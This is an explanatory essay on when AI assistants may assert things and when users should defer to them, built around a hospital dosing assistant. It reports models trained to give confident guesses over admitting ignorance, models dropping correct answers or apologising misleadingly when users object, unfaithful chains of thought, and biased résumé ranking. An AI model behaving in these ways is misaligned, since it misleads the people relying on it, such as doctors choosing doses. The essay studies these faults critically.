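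*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on sentences of this kind, using 200 statements. Most models rated the sentences more sensible than flat contradictions but less sensible than ordinary sentences, as people do. Their responses also depended on whether the speaker was asserting anything. When the speaker was only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, the share of such sentences the models accepted rose by 40 percentage points without step-by-step reasoning and 53 with it. For ordinary sentences, the same change added 15 points without reasoning and 6 with it.

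The researchers then described Robin's evidence and beliefs in 12 situations and asked the models how likely she was to make various statements. In one, she has evidence that something is true but believes it is false, as when engineers have shown that a glass skywalk is safe but she can't bring herself to trust it. Nearly all the models rated her as fairly likely to say that it wasn't safe. Zheng and colleagues conclude that most of the models follow a belief norm, "Assert only what you believe", rather than one that requires justification.

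That would conflict with the judgments of the people who disapproved of Carlos's hunch, but the models were asked how likely Robin was to say something, not whether she should. People often say things they believe on poor evidence, so the models' answers are compatible with the view that Robin shouldn't.

The researchers also asked the models which situations Robin might be in if she said the paradoxical sentence. The models often chose situations in which, by their own earlier ratings, she would not have said it. With reasoning on, they accepted between 27% and 58% of the situations they should have ruled out, depending on the model family. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 named Moore in more than 89% of their reasoning traces. Zheng and colleagues think the models have learned the paradox as a fact about certain sentences, without deriving it from what assertion requires of a speaker.

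The test examines how models interpret Robin, not how they answer questions themselves, but it suggests that when a model can explain the rules of assertion, this is only weak evidence that its own answers follow them.

### Placing the duty on people

The airport is responsible for the gate announcement whether an employee or a computer makes it. Perhaps the same is true of the hospital assistant, and the norms bind the people behind it. Philip Nickel proposed a view of this kind in 2013. On this view, an AI system's statement is a **proxy assertion**, made on behalf of a person or organisation. Williams and Bayne explain the view with Nickel's example of a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She speaks to the shopkeeper, but her father is responsible for the request.

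The view works best when an organisation clearly takes responsibility for the output. Green and Michel describe a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a bank whose program gives a customer a credit score of 550. The bank's system then rejects her mortgage application without human involvement. If the score is wrong, she has a complaint against the bank, whatever we decide about the program.

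Williams and Bayne raise two objections to the view that a general-purpose chatbot speaks as its company's proxy. First, nobody at the company has seen or endorsed the particular sentence the chatbot gives a user. Second, a proxy either passes on someone else's words, as a person reading from a script does, or decides what to say on that person's behalf. A chatbot does more than read a script, but to decide what to say on the company's behalf, it would need the understanding and attitudes that the proxy view was meant to make unnecessary.

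These objections count against calling the chatbot's sentence the company's assertion, but the company may still have a duty. The maker of a thermometer asserts nothing when a nurse reads 39°C, but it is responsible for selling one that gives false readings. According to HERA's summary, Cristina Voinea and colleagues argue that companies can be responsible for harm from chatbots because they keep meaningful control and oversight after release. Companies and hospitals also meet Butlin and Viebahn's third condition, since losing credibility is bad for them.

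What the duty requires depends on the norm. If the hospital had to ensure that every dose stated was correct, it would be at fault for the misprinted 36 mg but not for the lucky guess. If it had to ensure that every dose stated had a good enough basis, it would be at fault for the lucky guess, and for the misprint only if it should have caught the error. The second duty is easier to build into a system. The hospital could prevent the system from stating a dose without qualification unless the search had found the current guideline and the guideline contained that figure. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026) proposes a constraint on public machine speech in the spirit of L. E. J. Brouwer, a mathematician who held that one may assert a mathematical statement only with a proof.

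The developer and the hospital may also be responsible for different failures. The developer decides how the model behaves when a search fails, while the hospital chooses the guideline and keeps it up to date. If a search fails and the screen doesn't show it, that is probably a fault in the design, while an outdated guideline is the hospital's fault.

### The charge of indifference to truth

In *On Bullshit* (2005), Harry Frankfurt distinguished the liar, who has to keep track of the truth to hide it, from the bullshitter, who doesn't care whether what he says is true. In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue that ChatGPT produces text without concern for its truth, which makes its output bullshit even if the program has no intention of misleading anyone.

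*The Polite Liar* traces the same fault to training with human ratings. Raters tend to prefer confident, complete and polite replies, so training rewards a model more for a plausible answer than for admitting ignorance. If someone asks when a package will arrive, a model with no access to the delivery records may answer "within 3-5 business days". The essay calls this structural indifference because it depends on what the training rewards, not on anyone's motives.

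If the reward causes the fault, changing the reward should reduce it, and the experiments with abstention suggest that it does. Llama 3 8B abstained far more often once its training penalised wrong answers, and Gemini 4 Carbon mostly abstained on AA-Omniscience when it did not have the right answer. A system wholly indifferent to truth would have no basis for answering some of these questions and declining others.

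There is also evidence from inside the models. Williams and Bayne describe work by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found activation patterns in two Llama models that tracked whether a statement was true. Shifting the activations along these patterns made the models treat false statements as true and true statements as false. Truth evidently makes some difference to how these models process a statement, though some researchers are cautious about calling such patterns beliefs.

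The charge of indifference to truth therefore fails as a claim about language models in general, though it may fit particular ones. Even raters who like confident answers will mark down an error they notice, so their ratings carry some information about truth. A model rewarded only for right answers is like a student who guesses on every question she can't answer because she wants the marks, and so it is not indifferent to truth either.

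That student ignores whether she has a basis for her answer. A penalty for wrong answers makes her guess less often, but a correct guess still earns full marks. Models trained to abstain are in the same position, since they get the same reward for a lucky "26 mg" as for one from the guideline. Their training discourages answers that are likely to be false, but it doesn't separately discourage answers without a source.

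### Hedged answers

A speaker without enough basis for a flat statement does not have to stay silent. She can **hedge**, which means qualifying a statement so that it claims less. In the lottery example, a friend who knew only the odds had no business saying "Your ticket lost", but nobody would object if she said "Your ticket almost certainly lost". A hedge replaces one claim with another, and the new claim needs its own basis:

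| Reply | What the speaker needs |
|---|---|
| "The maximum is 26 mg." | A good basis for the dose |
| "The maximum is probably 26 mg." | A good basis for thinking 26 mg more likely than not |
| "The hospital's guideline lists 26 mg." | To have found that figure in the guideline |
| "I could not find the guideline, but my best guess is 26 mg." | To have searched without success, and to have no better candidate |

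Naming the source is especially useful in the case of the misprint, because "The hospital's guideline lists 36 mg" is true even though "The maximum is 36 mg" is false. The doctor also knows where to look if the figure surprises her. A person who names the source this way satisfies all four norms. An assistant that guesses with 10% confidence can't properly say "probably", but it can give the last reply in the table.

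A tester can check the accuracy of a system's hedges in two ways. She can count how many of the answers containing "probably" are right. She can also compare the wording with another measure of the system's confidence, such as how often its answers agree when she repeats the question. If 35 of 50 attempts amount to "26 mg", then "probably" fits, "certainly" overstates the system's confidence and "I have no idea" understates it. The two checks can give different results. If a model always repeats the same misconception without hedging, its wording matches its confidence, but the answer is wrong.

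A written percentage is the easiest hedge to check because it is already a number. In experiments on stated confidence, models' percentages were often far too high on hard questions and changed with the wording of the prompt. A model might do better or worse with words than with percentages, so a hospital would have to test the phrases its own assistant uses.

A test would also have to check that the assistant's hedges vary with the evidence. An assistant that ended every answer with "but please confirm this with a pharmacist" would seldom mislead anyone about its reliability, but it would not help a doctor decide which doses to confirm. The tester could hide the dosing guideline and ask for the dose again. If the assistant still answers "The maximum is 26 mg", its unhedged answers do not show that it has found a source.

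## When a user may defer to an AI system

Suppose the assistant passes that test and states a dose without hedging only when it has found the guideline. The doctor still has to decide whether to take its word or look the dose up herself. People face the same choice with human advisers, and philosophers usually say it is reasonable to defer to an adviser who is an epistemic authority for you on that question.

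### Authority and expertise

Linda Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* (2012) gives the best-known account of what makes someone an epistemic authority. According to the summary in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, someone is an authority for you on an issue if you rationally judge that she can reach a more accurate conclusion about it than you could alone.

Jäger's definition is stricter. It requires the source to be much better placed than you. If the doctor answers 80% of drug questions correctly and the assistant 81%, the assistant could be an authority for her on Zagzebski's account but not on Jäger's. His definition also requires you to be right that the source is much better placed. On the day the assistant's search failed without any sign on the screen, the doctor had good reason to think it was better placed than she was, but it was guessing. By Jäger's definition it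 was not an authority for her, although she couldn't have known that.

On both accounts, authority depends on the question as well as on who is asking. The assistant may be an authority on fenfluramine for a doctor who seldom treats epilepsy, but not on whether her patient took his medicine this morning. For that, she should ask the nurse who gave it to him. Expertise doesn't depend on who is asking, so two equally good neurologists are both experts even though neither is an authority for the other.

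Whether a chatbot is an authority depends on the user. Claude Fable 5.1 correctly answered 68% of the questions on AA-Omniscience, which covers 42 topics. Hardly anyone could match that over the whole test, but many people could probably beat it in their own field.

### Can a machine be an authority?

On the standard view, an authority knows or understands much more about a subject than a novice does. If language models have no beliefs, they can't know or understand anything, so they can't be authorities. Rico Hauswald discussed this argument in *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025). According to Mizrahi's *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (2025), Hauswald noticed that users relate to language models much as novices relate to human experts. Hauswald chose to change the standard view rather than deny that models are authorities or grant that they have beliefs. On his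 account, a user defers to a model when she takes its output as a strong enough sign of the truth to believe what it suggests. The output is suitable for this if it is reliably related to the truth.

Lange also thinks that some AI systems can be authorities. He points out that some read medical scans more accurately than doctors do, that they can find patterns no person could, and that laypeople can't follow their workings any better than they can follow a specialist's reasoning. He finds it so clear that such systems already serve as authorities that he counts this against any definition of authority that requires beliefs. This argument will persuade only readers who find it equally clear that these systems are authorities.

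Because an AI assistant answers questions on almost any subject, its user has to work out which subjects it is good at, as she would with a human adviser. A thermometer's user doesn't have to do this, since she already knows the one thing it measures. This difference is a reply to the objection that Hauswald's account is too broad because a thermometer reading is also a reliable sign of the truth. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* accepts that an AI tool can be a legitimate authority for a limited task if the user understands what the tool does. In its example, a researcher has a model summarise articles she has chosen, knowing that it doesn't check whether they are true or look for missing ones. This is a rather modest kind of authority, since she must still compare the summary with the originals.

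One of Mizrahi's two arguments against Hauswald is that if language models are bullshit machines in Frankfurt's sense, nobody owes their output the respect due to an authority. Hauswald replied in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective with *Why Shouldn't There be Reliable "Bullshit Machines"?* The question is fair, since his account requires a source to be reliable but doesn't require it to care about the truth.

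Mizrahi's other argument is that a model can't take responsibility for what it produces. Sparrow et al. (2025) similarly conclude in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief only if someone accepts responsibility for them. This requirement seems too strong, because the evidence for the doses in a sound guideline would be just as strong if its publisher went bankrupt. Accountability still matters as evidence, since a hospital that is held responsible for wrong doses has a reason to prevent them, and the doctor can take that into account.

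Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, reject the idea that people might be obliged to rely on an AI system only because its predictions are very accurate. They argue that expertise requires intellectual abilities and a relation to understanding that AI systems lack. In their view, a person who successfully makes an AI system part of her own work forms a hybrid agent with it that can be both an expert and an authority. A radiologist who knows what her image-reading program tends to miss might be part of such a hybrid. The proposal fits her case well but doesn't explain when she should accept the program's answer over her own. It also gives little guidance to someone using a chatbot alone at home.

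The main point of Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, is that people who compare AI to human experts need not claim that AI is an expert, only that it can be a source of epistemic authority and trust. They were replying to a different critic, but the point also applies here. The two sides may not be very far apart, since Ferrario and colleagues allow AI systems a weak authority in certain contexts, according to *New Publication*, a notice about their paper from the University of Zurich's Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine.

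In *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, DuVall (2026) argues that a language model can be a credible expert under limited conditions, but not a credible source in the way an ordinary person is. Suppose a new neighbour tells you that the main road is closed. Some philosophers think you may believe her unless you have a reason not to, while others think you first need positive evidence that she is reliable. DuVall concludes that a model's word does not justify belief by itself under any of the main theories of this kind. Users therefore need evidence that a model is reliable before they rely on it, such as test results on questions like theirs.

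*The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026) argues that revising concepts to fit AI does little to solve the important questions. That is largely true of the doctor's question. Whether or not we call the assistant an authority, she still has to decide how much weight to give its answer when she disagrees with it.

### Replacing your reasons or weighing them

Zagzebski holds that an authority's answer should replace your own reasons about the question, which philosophers call **preemption**. The main argument for it is that if a source has a better track record than you do, you will be right most often by adopting its answer every time. On a **total-evidence view**, by contrast, the authority's answer is a strong reason that you should weigh together with your others.

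Suppose a doctor wants to know whether a patient's rash is an allergic reaction to a drug, and that yes and no are equally likely at the start. On questions like this an AI system is right 90% of the time and the doctor 80%, whichever answer is true, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 such questions we should expect:

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 72 | 18 |
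| **AI wrong** | 8 | 2 |

The doctor thinks the rash is an allergic reaction, but the AI says it is not. They disagree on 26 of the 100 questions, and the AI is right on 18 of those, so the probability that it is right about the rash is 18 ÷ 26, or about 69%. Under preemption, the doctor's own opinion would no longer count, so she would be 90% confident that the AI is right.

On both views, she should accept the AI's answer, since 69% is well above the 31% chance that she is right. The track-record argument is therefore sound about which answer to adopt, but it doesn't establish how confident she should be, which can change what she does next. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, she should act on the AI's answer only when it is at least 75% likely to be correct. She would act on it at 90%, but at 69% she should order another test.

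The AI is right on 90% of the 100 questions overall, but when it and the doctor agree, which happens 74 times, it is right 72 times, or 97%. If she assumes 90% for every answer, her confidence is calibrated but, like System A's, doesn't help her decide which answers to check. Her own opinion would help, even though it is less reliable than the AI's.

All this assumes that the errors are independent. Often they won't be, because the doctor and the AI may have learned from the same textbook, or find the same patients difficult. If we keep their accuracy at 90% and 80% but change how often both are wrong, the figures become:

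| Both wrong, per 100 questions | Questions on which they disagree | AI right when they disagree | AI right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (independent errors) | 26 | 69% | 97% |
| 5 | 20 | 75% | 94% |
| 8.75 | 12.5 | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 10 | 100% | 89% |

The more errors the doctor and the AI share, the more likely the AI is to be right when they disagree, and the weaker their agreement is as evidence that their answer is correct. In the last row, the doctor makes every mistake the AI makes and ten more of her own, so she is wrong whenever they disagree.

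Preemption gives the right figure only in the third row. There, the doctor agrees with the AI seven times out of eight whether the AI is right or wrong, so her opinion adds no information to its answer. Something like this could happen if she always read the AI's answer before examining the patient and let it sway her. Writing down her own view first would help keep her opinion informative.

The doctor's 80% is also an average, and it may not fit this case. Suppose she knows that the rash appeared the day before the patient first took the drug, and nobody told the AI. That fact nearly settles the question, and it would be absurd to ignore it just because the AI has the better record. A defender of preemption can agree, because the AI's record comes from questions where it had the relevant facts, so the doctor has reason to doubt that the record applies here. But she can notice that the AI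 lacked a relevant fact only if she keeps thinking about the patient after it has answered.

Lange believes that AI makes the standard objections to preemption more serious. An authority can overlook something the user knows, and users may assume that a system with an excellent record has considered everything. People can become trapped in a community that trusts bad authorities, and this is harder to notice when an algorithm also selects what they read. Preemption also requires people to set aside their own reasons. A human specialist can usually give a patient some reasons for the advice, but an opaque system may give only a verdict.

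He therefore proposes a total-evidence view on which users defer by default and stop when any of four conditions holds. In the hospital, these might be:

- The question falls outside the domain in which someone has validated the system. For example, the hospital tested it on doses for adults, and the patient is a child.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors, such as the pharmacy's warning about several wrong doses.
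- A comparably reliable authority disagrees, for instance an experienced pharmacist.
- The user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider, such as a medicine missing from the patient's record.

This checklist is usable, but it provides less information than the calculation. If the doctor's 80% is not comparable to the AI's 90%, and she knows nothing that the AI doesn't, none of the checklist's conditions applies and she should defer. Yet on the total-evidence view itself, her own reasons still count. The two are consistent if we read the checklist as a rule about which answer to accept and work out separately how confident to be.

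Lange thinks his view gives a reason for human oversight that doesn't depend on moral or political values. He also expects it to preserve doctors' skills, because they must stay alert for the four conditions. Whether it would is an empirical question, since a doctor who almost never finds a reason to overrule the system may stop checking for one.

He also concludes that few current systems easily qualify as authorities, since they would need sustained accuracy in their domain, continuing checks, and a way for users to notice when they should not defer. Narrow programs for reading medical images come closest, but even for them a record like the 90% above can be hard to establish. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* cites a systematic review of studies claiming that AI performed better than clinicians. Only a tiny fraction of those studies had a design that could reliably support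 the claim. Newer systems may well be better, but a hospital would still need results from patients like its own.

### Does users' trust follow reliability?

Most people never see such test results, so they have to judge a system by using it. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* gives the example of a washing machine that keeps underestimating how long a cycle will take. Its owner soon learns to ignore the estimate because she sees when the washing is done. A person who asks a chatbot about a symptom may never find out whether the answer was right, and so has little basis for judging the chatbot. The paper also reports that fewer than 1% of people who see a Google AI Overview click a link to check it. Some may have wanted only a rough idea, so the figure doesn't show that they all believed what they read.

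In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed people a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, with its explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People's confidence tended to be higher than the model's, and they were worse than the model at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate.

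When the researchers then reworded the explanations to express more or less certainty, according to the model's internal confidence, both gaps narrowed. Much of the problem was therefore that the usual wording left out useful information the model had about its own reliability.

Medical advice is a harder test because the reader often can't judge the content at all. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked 300 people without medical training to rate answers to patients' questions. Some answers came from doctors on an online health service, and others from a language model, which physicians had labelled as high or low in accuracy. Participants could not reliably tell the doctors' answers from the model's. They rated even the low-accuracy answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors', and many said they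 would follow advice that could have harmed them.

Laypeople missed the medical errors, which is unsurprising because people who could spot them would have little need to ask. The more useful finding is that nothing else about the bad answers put the laypeople off. A layperson can't apply most of Lange's conditions because she has no list of the system's recurring errors and doesn't know where anyone has validated it. She may, however, know something about her own body that she hasn't mentioned.

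An AI system that hedges can lose some of its users' trust and leave them better informed. In a study by Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers contained first-person expressions of doubt, people agreed with them less often and got more questions right, apparently because they followed fewer of its wrong answers, though they still followed some. An impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

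Displayed reasoning may have the opposite effect. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* argues that a visible chain of thought, with phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence", makes a system look able to think a problem through. That alone doesn't make people defer, since we wouldn't ask everyone who can think to calculate a dose. People also have to believe that the system is better at the task than they are. The paper argues that users with both impressions are more likely to conclude from good performance on one narrow task that the system is competent in general. Users may not even see the full chain of thought, because many products show only a summary by a smaller model or a label such as "analysing".

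The paper's argument for this is conceptual, not experimental. Steyvers and colleagues' finding about longer explanations is consistent with it, and the paper cites other work in which an explanation increased trust even though its content was random. But the paper goes too far in recommending that users be actively discouraged from asking models for their reasons. A doctor who asks why the maximum is 17 mg may be told that the patient takes stiripentol and clobazam, which she can check in the patient's record. Without reasons, she could only accept or reject the number, which is Lange's worry about opaque systems. Reasons are dangerous when she can't check them, because they may increase her confidence without giving her more evidence.

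### When the user disagrees

Users can also question an answer and see how the system responds. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 14 models and 2,310 scenarios. Each model answered questions on health, law, finance, politics, religion, science and history. The researchers then challenged the answer with a prepared sentence. Some challenges disputed the answer itself, from the mild "I don't think that's quite right" to the strong "That's completely false". Others attacked the model's evidence, its competence or its right to give advice. None of the challenges depended on whether the answer was correct.

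Llama 3.3 70B, which was also one of the 14 models tested, labelled all 32,340 replies:

| What happened to the original claim | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| The model kept it | 65.0% |
| The model softened it | 18.4% |
| The model dropped it | 15.1% |
| The model replaced it with another | 1.5% |

It can be hard to tell whether a model has kept a claim or softened it. Two human annotators agreed on the label for only 69% of a sample of replies, though they agreed more often on whether the model had kept or dropped its claim. Earlier studies found that models yielded more often. Alnasser and colleagues cite one from 2024 in which models reversed their answers about 46% of the time when the user asked "Are you sure?"

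GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8% of replies, while DeepSeek 7B, a small model, did so in 40%. Size and capability did not explain these differences, because some leading models dropped their claims far more often than others. About 96% of the original answers to the factual questions were correct, so on those questions at least, a model that often dropped its answer must usually have dropped a correct one.

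Tone was a poor guide to whether a model had changed its answer. The replies apologised, praised the user or otherwise sided with them 85% of the time, and openly resisted in only 2.3%. About a third contained an explicit apology, but 59% of those still made the original claim. A user who reads "You're right, I apologise" may therefore wrongly assume that the model has corrected its answer.

Models also referred the user to an outside expert or source in 57% of replies about health advice and 49% of those about legal advice, compared with 6% for factual questions. Advice to consult a doctor could be sensible for a patient, but it is of little use to a doctor who is already seeing the patient.

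The calculation about the rash shows how much a system should lower its confidence when a user merely disagrees. If the doctor is right 80% of the time and her errors are independent of the AI's, her disagreement should lower the AI's confidence from 90% to 69%. The AI can reasonably soften its answer, but it should not drop it. If the user is right only half the time on such questions, the objection carries no information, and the AI's confidence should stay at 90%. A flat "That's completely false" from a stranger is probably closer to this second case.

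If the AI gives way whenever the doctor objects, its final answer always matches hers, so it is right on 80 questions out of 100 instead of 90. It was an authority for her before she objected, but once it only repeats her opinion, it is no better placed than she is. If she believes that it has independently come round to her view, she may also take her answer to be about 97% certain. On the 26 questions where they first disagreed, she was right only eight times, or 31%.

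A system that never changed its answer when challenged would be no better as an authority. If the assistant has read "36 mg" in a misprinted guideline and the doctor tells it that the manufacturer's leaflet lists 26 mg, it should reconsider. The challenges that Alnasser and colleagues prepared contained no new facts of this kind, so their results can't distinguish a model that keeps its answer because the evidence still supports it from one that would keep it whatever the user said.

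A hospital could test for both faults by challenging the same correct answer in two separate conversations. In each, the assistant first gives a dose of 26 mg for a patient who takes no other drugs. In one conversation, the tester then says only that the dose is wrong. In the other, she says that the patient has just started taking stiripentol and clobazam. The assistant should keep its answer after the bare objection and change it to 17 mg after learning about the new drugs.

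## Whether accuracy or authority should decide deployment

The hospital has to decide whether to install the assistant before any doctor can defer to it. Nobody can examine every future answer, so the hospital needs a general rule.

The **accuracy rule** is to deploy a system for a task when its tested error rate is no higher than that of whatever people would otherwise use. If doctors who look up doses themselves get 5% wrong and the assistant gets 4% wrong, the assistant qualifies, however it arrives at its answers. The alternative may be a pharmacist in a large hospital, or a tired nurse with a leaflet in a remote clinic at night. A more careful version of the rule gives extra weight to the most harmful errors.

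The **authority rule** is to let a system answer only when four conditions hold:

- The system can show a basis for the answer, such as a page the user can open.
- The question lies within a stated domain.
- The system can abstain.
- Some person or organisation is answerable for the result.

"Authority" here means a defensible right to answer, which a source can have without being an epistemic authority for the user.

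Deciding deployment by accuracy or by authority would exclude an assistant that always guesses at doses. The two rules lead to different decisions about a system that is nearly always right but can't show why, and about one that shows its sources but makes more errors than its rival.

### The case for accuracy

The philosopher Alex John London made an influential case for accuracy in 2019. Critics had argued that doctors shouldn't rely on "black box" programs, whose workings nobody can follow, because experts should be able to explain their advice. London replied that medicine often fails to meet this standard. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and researchers are still unsure why lithium steadies mood. Even when a drug has done well in trials, a doctor has to rely on experience to treat patients older or sicker than those in the trials, and an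 equally good colleague might decide differently.

Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, on the theory that this would stop the cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was false. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease. One trial tested beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A in people at high risk of lung cancer. Researchers stopped it early because those who took the supplements were more likely to get cancer, and to die, than those who didn't.

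A program has an advantage over a doctor's judgement here, because testers can run it on thousands of past cases and count its errors. According to the summary in *Diffused responsibility*, London thinks this kind of validation should take precedence over explanation, and that making a system interpretable can sometimes deceive or harm people. Suppose 10,000 people with cancer have a scan. An opaque program misses 4% of the cancers, and a program that doctors can interpret misses 6%. A hospital that insists on the second program will miss 200 more cancers, so it needs a good explanation of how interpretability benefits those patients.

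London's argument is strong against anyone who demands to know how a treatment or a program works, but the authority rule requires only a basis that the doctor can show. A doctor who prescribes lithium can't explain its effect, but she can point to the evidence that it helps. A supporter of accuracy will say that a program's test results are the same kind of basis. However, those results apply to a class of scans, and someone still has to decide whether this patient's scan belongs to that class. Prescribing lithium requires a similar judgment, but the doctor can watch whether her patient improves and stop the drug if he doesn't. If a program misses a cancer, she may find out only when it is too late to treat.

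Chan (2023) disagrees with London. In *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, he argues that even if an opaque program is reliable, doctors who can't explain their decisions to patients provide less effective and less respectful care. He would allow such programs only for patients in dire straits, or as a "co-pilot", like a spellchecker, whose results the doctor can confirm for herself. The co-pilot exception gives up much of what London wants. If the doctor has to confirm every result, the program can catch her oversights, but it can't help with anything she is unable to see even when it is pointed out.

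### The case for authority

A good average can hide bad results for some groups. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) discusses an audit by Wilson and Caliskan of three models that match résumés to job descriptions. The auditors changed only the names on the résumés. The models favoured names associated with White people in 85.1% of the racial comparisons, and they favoured White men's names over Black men's in all 27 combinations of model and occupation. A program could show this bias even if most of the people it ranked highly were suitable. A supporter of accuracy can answer that testers should measure errors separately for each group. That would help, but they can only check the groups they think of.

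Test questions may also differ from real ones in ways that no amount of extra testing reveals. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted which patients with pneumonia would die. It was more accurate than simpler models, but it rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. In the hospital's records they died less often because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care. The prediction was correct for patients who received that care, but a hospital that used it to decide who could go home would have sent away some of the people who most needed treatment. More records of the same kind would have confirmed the pattern. Caruana's group preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

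The network passed a test of predicting who dies under existing care, but nobody tested it on predicting who would die if sent home. A supporter of accuracy can therefore rightly object that the accuracy rule did not fail here. But the rule becomes harder to apply, because someone has to notice that the two tasks differ. A readable model makes this much easier.

Accuracy also doesn't give people what they need to contest a decision. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* considers decisions to stop treatment that would no longer help. Families' disputes with hospitals over these decisions often arise because the hospital has not made clear whether the treatment wouldn't work or the hospital is rationing care. Families would not learn this from an opaque program, even one that predicts death more accurately than doctors do. The paper concedes that greater accuracy might outweigh this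 drawback. *"Just" accuracy?* goes further, arguing that fair procedure demands explanations when AI helps to allocate medical resources.

Allocation seems to be the clearest case for the authority rule, because a person who loses a hospital bed to someone else has a claim to the reasons even if the decision was correct, and a low error rate doesn't provide them. The argument is weaker for the maximum dose of fenfluramine, since a patient who receives the right dose has little to contest.

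### Where the rules conflict

Suppose a hospital's doctors currently look up every dose themselves, and the hospital is considering two systems. One is a general model that answers from its weights and gives no sources. The other is a guideline assistant, which answers only when it has found the dose in the current guideline, links to the page, and otherwise leaves the question to the doctor. The hospital tests both on 1,000 questions, of which 100 concern children:

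| Arrangement | Wrong doses, adults | Wrong doses, children | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors look up everything | 42 | 8 | 50 |
| General model answers everything | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| General model for adults, doctors for children | 15 | 8 | 23 |
| Guideline assistant, doctors when it abstains | 22 | 6 | 28 |

Taken literally, the accuracy rule permits the hospital to use the general model for everything, because that would result in 30 errors instead of 50. But it would also nearly double the number of wrong doses for children. If the hospital applies the rule to each group separately, it will use the model only for adults and make 23 errors. Applied this way, the accuracy rule restricts the model to a bounded domain, which is one of the authority rule's conditions.

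The two rules still conflict. The general model can't show a basis for its answers, so the authority rule excludes it even for adults. The hospital therefore has to choose the guideline assistant, which gives five more wrong doses per 1,000 questions than the general model.

A supporter of authority can object that the table measures what the systems say rather than what patients receive. Suppose that eight of the assistant's 28 errors came from the assistant itself and the other 20 from doctors, on the 200 questions where it abstained. A doctor who opens the linked page can spot a misread figure in seconds. If doctors catch six of the eight, the total falls to 22, which is fewer than the general model's. If they catch only four, the general model still has fewer errors. To check the general model's answers, doctors would have to look up the dose themselves, which is the work it was meant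 to save. The hospital therefore needs to test the doctors and the system together, and the accuracy rule supports doing so.

The guideline assistant has another advantage that a single test won't show. When someone finds a misprint in the guidelines, the hospital can correct the page, find every answer that cited it, and warn the doctors who received those answers. The hospital can't trace a wrong answer from the general model in this way.

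All these replies concern the number of wrong doses, now or later, so a supporter of accuracy can accept them. Much of the case for authority is therefore a case for measuring accuracy more carefully and for longer. The remaining issues are whether people are entitled to reasons and who is accountable for a mistake.

The authority rule also has a gap, since none of its four conditions includes an error rate. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt describe an evaluation by Magesh and colleagues of three legal research tools that gave answers with sources. Each tool hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of queries. Some cited cases didn't exist, and others were real but didn't support the claim. A lawyer could discover the second kind of error only by reading the case and working out whether the passage was part of the ruling. Such a tool could have a bounded domain, an option to abstain and a company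 behind it, and still mislead a lawyer without time to check.

### Proposals that combine the rules

The most direct combination is to make accuracy an entry test and add conditions on how a system behaves afterwards. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, propose something like this. They work at Google, and they are concerned with systems that look for information and spread it with little human supervision. Such systems, they argue, should have three properties:

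- **Demonstrable competence.** Before widespread deployment, the system should meet an agreed threshold in each domain, which experts could check with difficult and adversarial tasks.
- **Falsifiability.** The system should be able to report which evidence and tools it used, how it vetted its sources, and what would make its conclusion no longer hold.
- **Virtuous behaviour.** The system should avoid false statements, be honest about its limits and revise its conclusions when the evidence changes.

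They would also test competence over time. For example, a system that learns of a new pope should update its other claims about the Catholic Church's views.

Marchal and colleagues identify a limit to the accuracy rule. If a system comes to know more than people do in some field, nobody will have correct answers to check it against. Testers would then have to judge whether its reasoning is plausible, consistent and testable. The accuracy rule therefore works best for questions that people can already answer, such as the dose of a known drug.

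Falsifiability is currently the hardest of the three properties to achieve. The paper acknowledges that a model's chain of thought is often unfaithful. A hospital could partly avoid this problem by keeping its own log of the pages the assistant retrieved and the programs it called. The log wouldn't prove that the assistant used a page, but it wouldn't depend on the assistant's account of its own reasoning.

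Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt start from the user's position. They ask when a particular person has adequate grounds to rely on a particular answer, which they call **warranted reliance**. Their framework takes accuracy for granted and adds three conditions:

- **Epistemic humility.** The system communicates the limits of its answer and what the user should do about them, and it keeps doing so as the conversation goes on.
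- **Epistemic access.** The user can find out what evidence supports a claim and why the system chose it, and can challenge the answer.
- **Resistance to epistemic injustice.** The system does not discount people's knowledge or needs because of who they are.

Each of the three conditions has a threshold that depends on the context, and a high score on one can't make up for failing another. A system that explained its sources very well but overstated its confidence would fail. Averaging the three scores into a single trust score could hide that failure.

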